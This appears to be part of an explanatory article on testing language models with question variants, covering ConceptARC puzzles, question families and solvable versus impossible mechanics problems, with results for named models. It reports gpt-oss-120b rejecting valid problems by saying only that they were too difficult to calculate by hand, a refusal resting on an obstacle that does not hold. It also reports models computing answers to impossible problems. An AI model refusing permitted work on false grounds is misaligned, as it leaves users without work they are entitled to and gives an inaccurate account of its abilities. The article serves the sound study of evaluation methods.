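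The wrong grids would be better evidence. If a model has a partial rule, one alternative rule should explain most of its wrong grids for a puzzle. If it is making slips, the wrong cells should be in different places each time, and the model should often get the same grid right on another attempt.

Some of the puzzles might also be impossible to solve from the three examples, despite the manual check. For 69% of the puzzles, at least one of the tested models solved each of the ten grids, so those puzzles are probably sound. Nobody has tested people on ConceptARC-100, so it is unclear how often someone who had found the rule would complete all ten grids.

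### One bad question in a family

The best models also lost points for inconsistency on the elementary questions that Kelly and colleagues wrote in families of four. Among the 12 best models, between 61% and 85% of the families with any failure had only one failed question, whereas one might expect a model that lacks a skill, such as counting overlapping objects, to fail several.

Failing one question was also only weakly related to failing the others. Gemini 4 Carbon got all the required attempts right for 80.5% of the families, compared with the 77.4% expected if its failures on the four questions had been independent.

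Different models tended to fail the same question. In one family of four spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, with 78 wrong attempts out of 108. The other three had 11 wrong attempts out of 324 combined. The researchers had checked that all four required the same logic and had clear answers. The scores alone don't show whether the models shared a shortcut that works on three of the questions or whether the fourth is harder for them in a way the researchers didn't notice.

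Another model, Claude Fable 5.2, sorted the wrong answers by cause. In about 8% of wrong attempts, the model had answered a familiar version of the question, for example by giving the textbook answer to a riddle whose key condition had changed. This is good evidence of a memorised answer. In 40% of the failed combinations of model and question, the answer was off by one or had a single wrong element, which looks more like a slip or a visual error than a wrong method. A second model classified 32% this way, and no human annotators checked the labels.

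Kelly and colleagues also selected for questions that models fail, keeping a variant only if at least one of seven models got it wrong at least once. The failure rates are therefore higher than they would be for ordinary elementary questions, and are poor estimates of how often a model will fail simple questions that weren't selected this way.

Sound variants are also hard to write. After removing questions that people found too difficult, the researchers had 251 families. They then discarded 115, or 46%, because of problems such as ambiguous wording, wrong reference answers or variants that changed the task. Without that check, models would have lost points for many flaws in the test itself.

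### Problems that have no solution

Another kind of variant makes a solvable problem impossible. A model that applies a familiar procedure without checking whether it fits will still produce a number, while one that understands the problem should answer that no solution exists.

Yang and Wang wrote 30 such pairs for their mechanics study and gave them to 14 models in September and October 2026. The two problems in a pair differ in one given value or assumption. Two independent solution methods confirmed the answers to the valid problems and confirmed that the flawed ones were impossible. The models had to end each reply with the status "solved" or "cannot solve", and the prompt didn't warn them that a problem might be flawed.

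In one pair, a beam rests on a bed that can push it up but not pull it down. Under the given loads, the left end lifts by 3.49 mm. In the flawed version, a gauge shows the left end 2.84 mm lower than before, which is impossible. GPT-6 Astra pointed out the contradiction and answered "cannot solve". Claude Sonnet 5 took the reading as confirmation that the end had stayed down, and Claude Haiku 4.5 based its calculation on the reading.

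Solving valid problems and rejecting impossible ones turned out to be fairly separate skills. The valid problems in this table are a separate set of 25:

| Model | Valid problems solved, of 25 | Impossible problems rejected, of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 25 | 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19 | 7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 16 | 28 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 13 | 3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0 | 10 |

A score for solving alone would put Opus 4.8 ahead of GPT-5.5, although Opus 4.8 accepted most of the impossible problems.

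The last row shows that a model can reject an impossible problem for the wrong reason. The open model gpt-oss-120b rejected ten flawed problems, but it also rejected 14 of their 30 valid counterparts, and each time it said only that the calculation was too difficult to do by hand. A grader can detect this from the rejected valid problems without reading the replies. The other 13 models named the actual flaw in 275 of their 279 rejections.

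Looking only at the status can also make a model seem worse at noticing flaws than it is. Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5 together failed to reject 12 of 90 flawed problems. In 11 of those cases, the model mentioned the flaw, solved a corrected problem and reported "solved". For the beam, Fable 5.1 wrote that the gauge reading was inconsistent and gave the solution with the end lifted. An engineer reading that reply would see the warning, which a program that reads only the status would miss.

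The results also varied between runs. Opus 5 rejected 23, 26 and 29 of the 30 flawed problems in its first three runs, but only 12 in a later run with the same prompts. Yang and Wang can't tell whether the company changed the model or the model's answers simply vary that much.

Next, they replaced "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asked for the type of defect and a reason. Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 then rejected all 30, up from 12 and nine respectively. But Opus 4.8 solved only 19 of the valid counterparts, down from 24, and Sonnet 5.5 solved 25, down from 29. Asking about flaws evidently made the models look for them or report them more often, and made the models somewhat worse at solving valid items. To learn how a model will behave in use, evaluators should therefore test it with the answer format it will have there.

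Older models had similar trouble with much simpler problems. In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (2026) altered the 100 original problems behind GSM-Symbolic and gave them to four models, including o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The stronger models coped well with rewording, typing errors and changed layouts. All four usually recognised when essential information was missing, but they did poorly on problems with an impossible premise, where they tended to calculate an answer anyway.

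### What a run of right answers leaves open

Even a perfect result on a set of variants is weaker evidence than it may seem. A model that would fail 26% of variants still has about a 5% chance of getting ten out of ten. The result also applies only to the kinds of change the test writer thought of. For example, if a developer has trained a model on thousands of puzzles from one generator, new puzzles from that generator won't show how the model handles a different kind.

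Passing also shows how widely a method works without identifying the method. A pupil who finds common factors by repeated subtraction will simplify any fraction correctly. One who secretly uses a calculator will do equally well on ordinary fractions, but might fail on one with numbers too long for the calculator's display.
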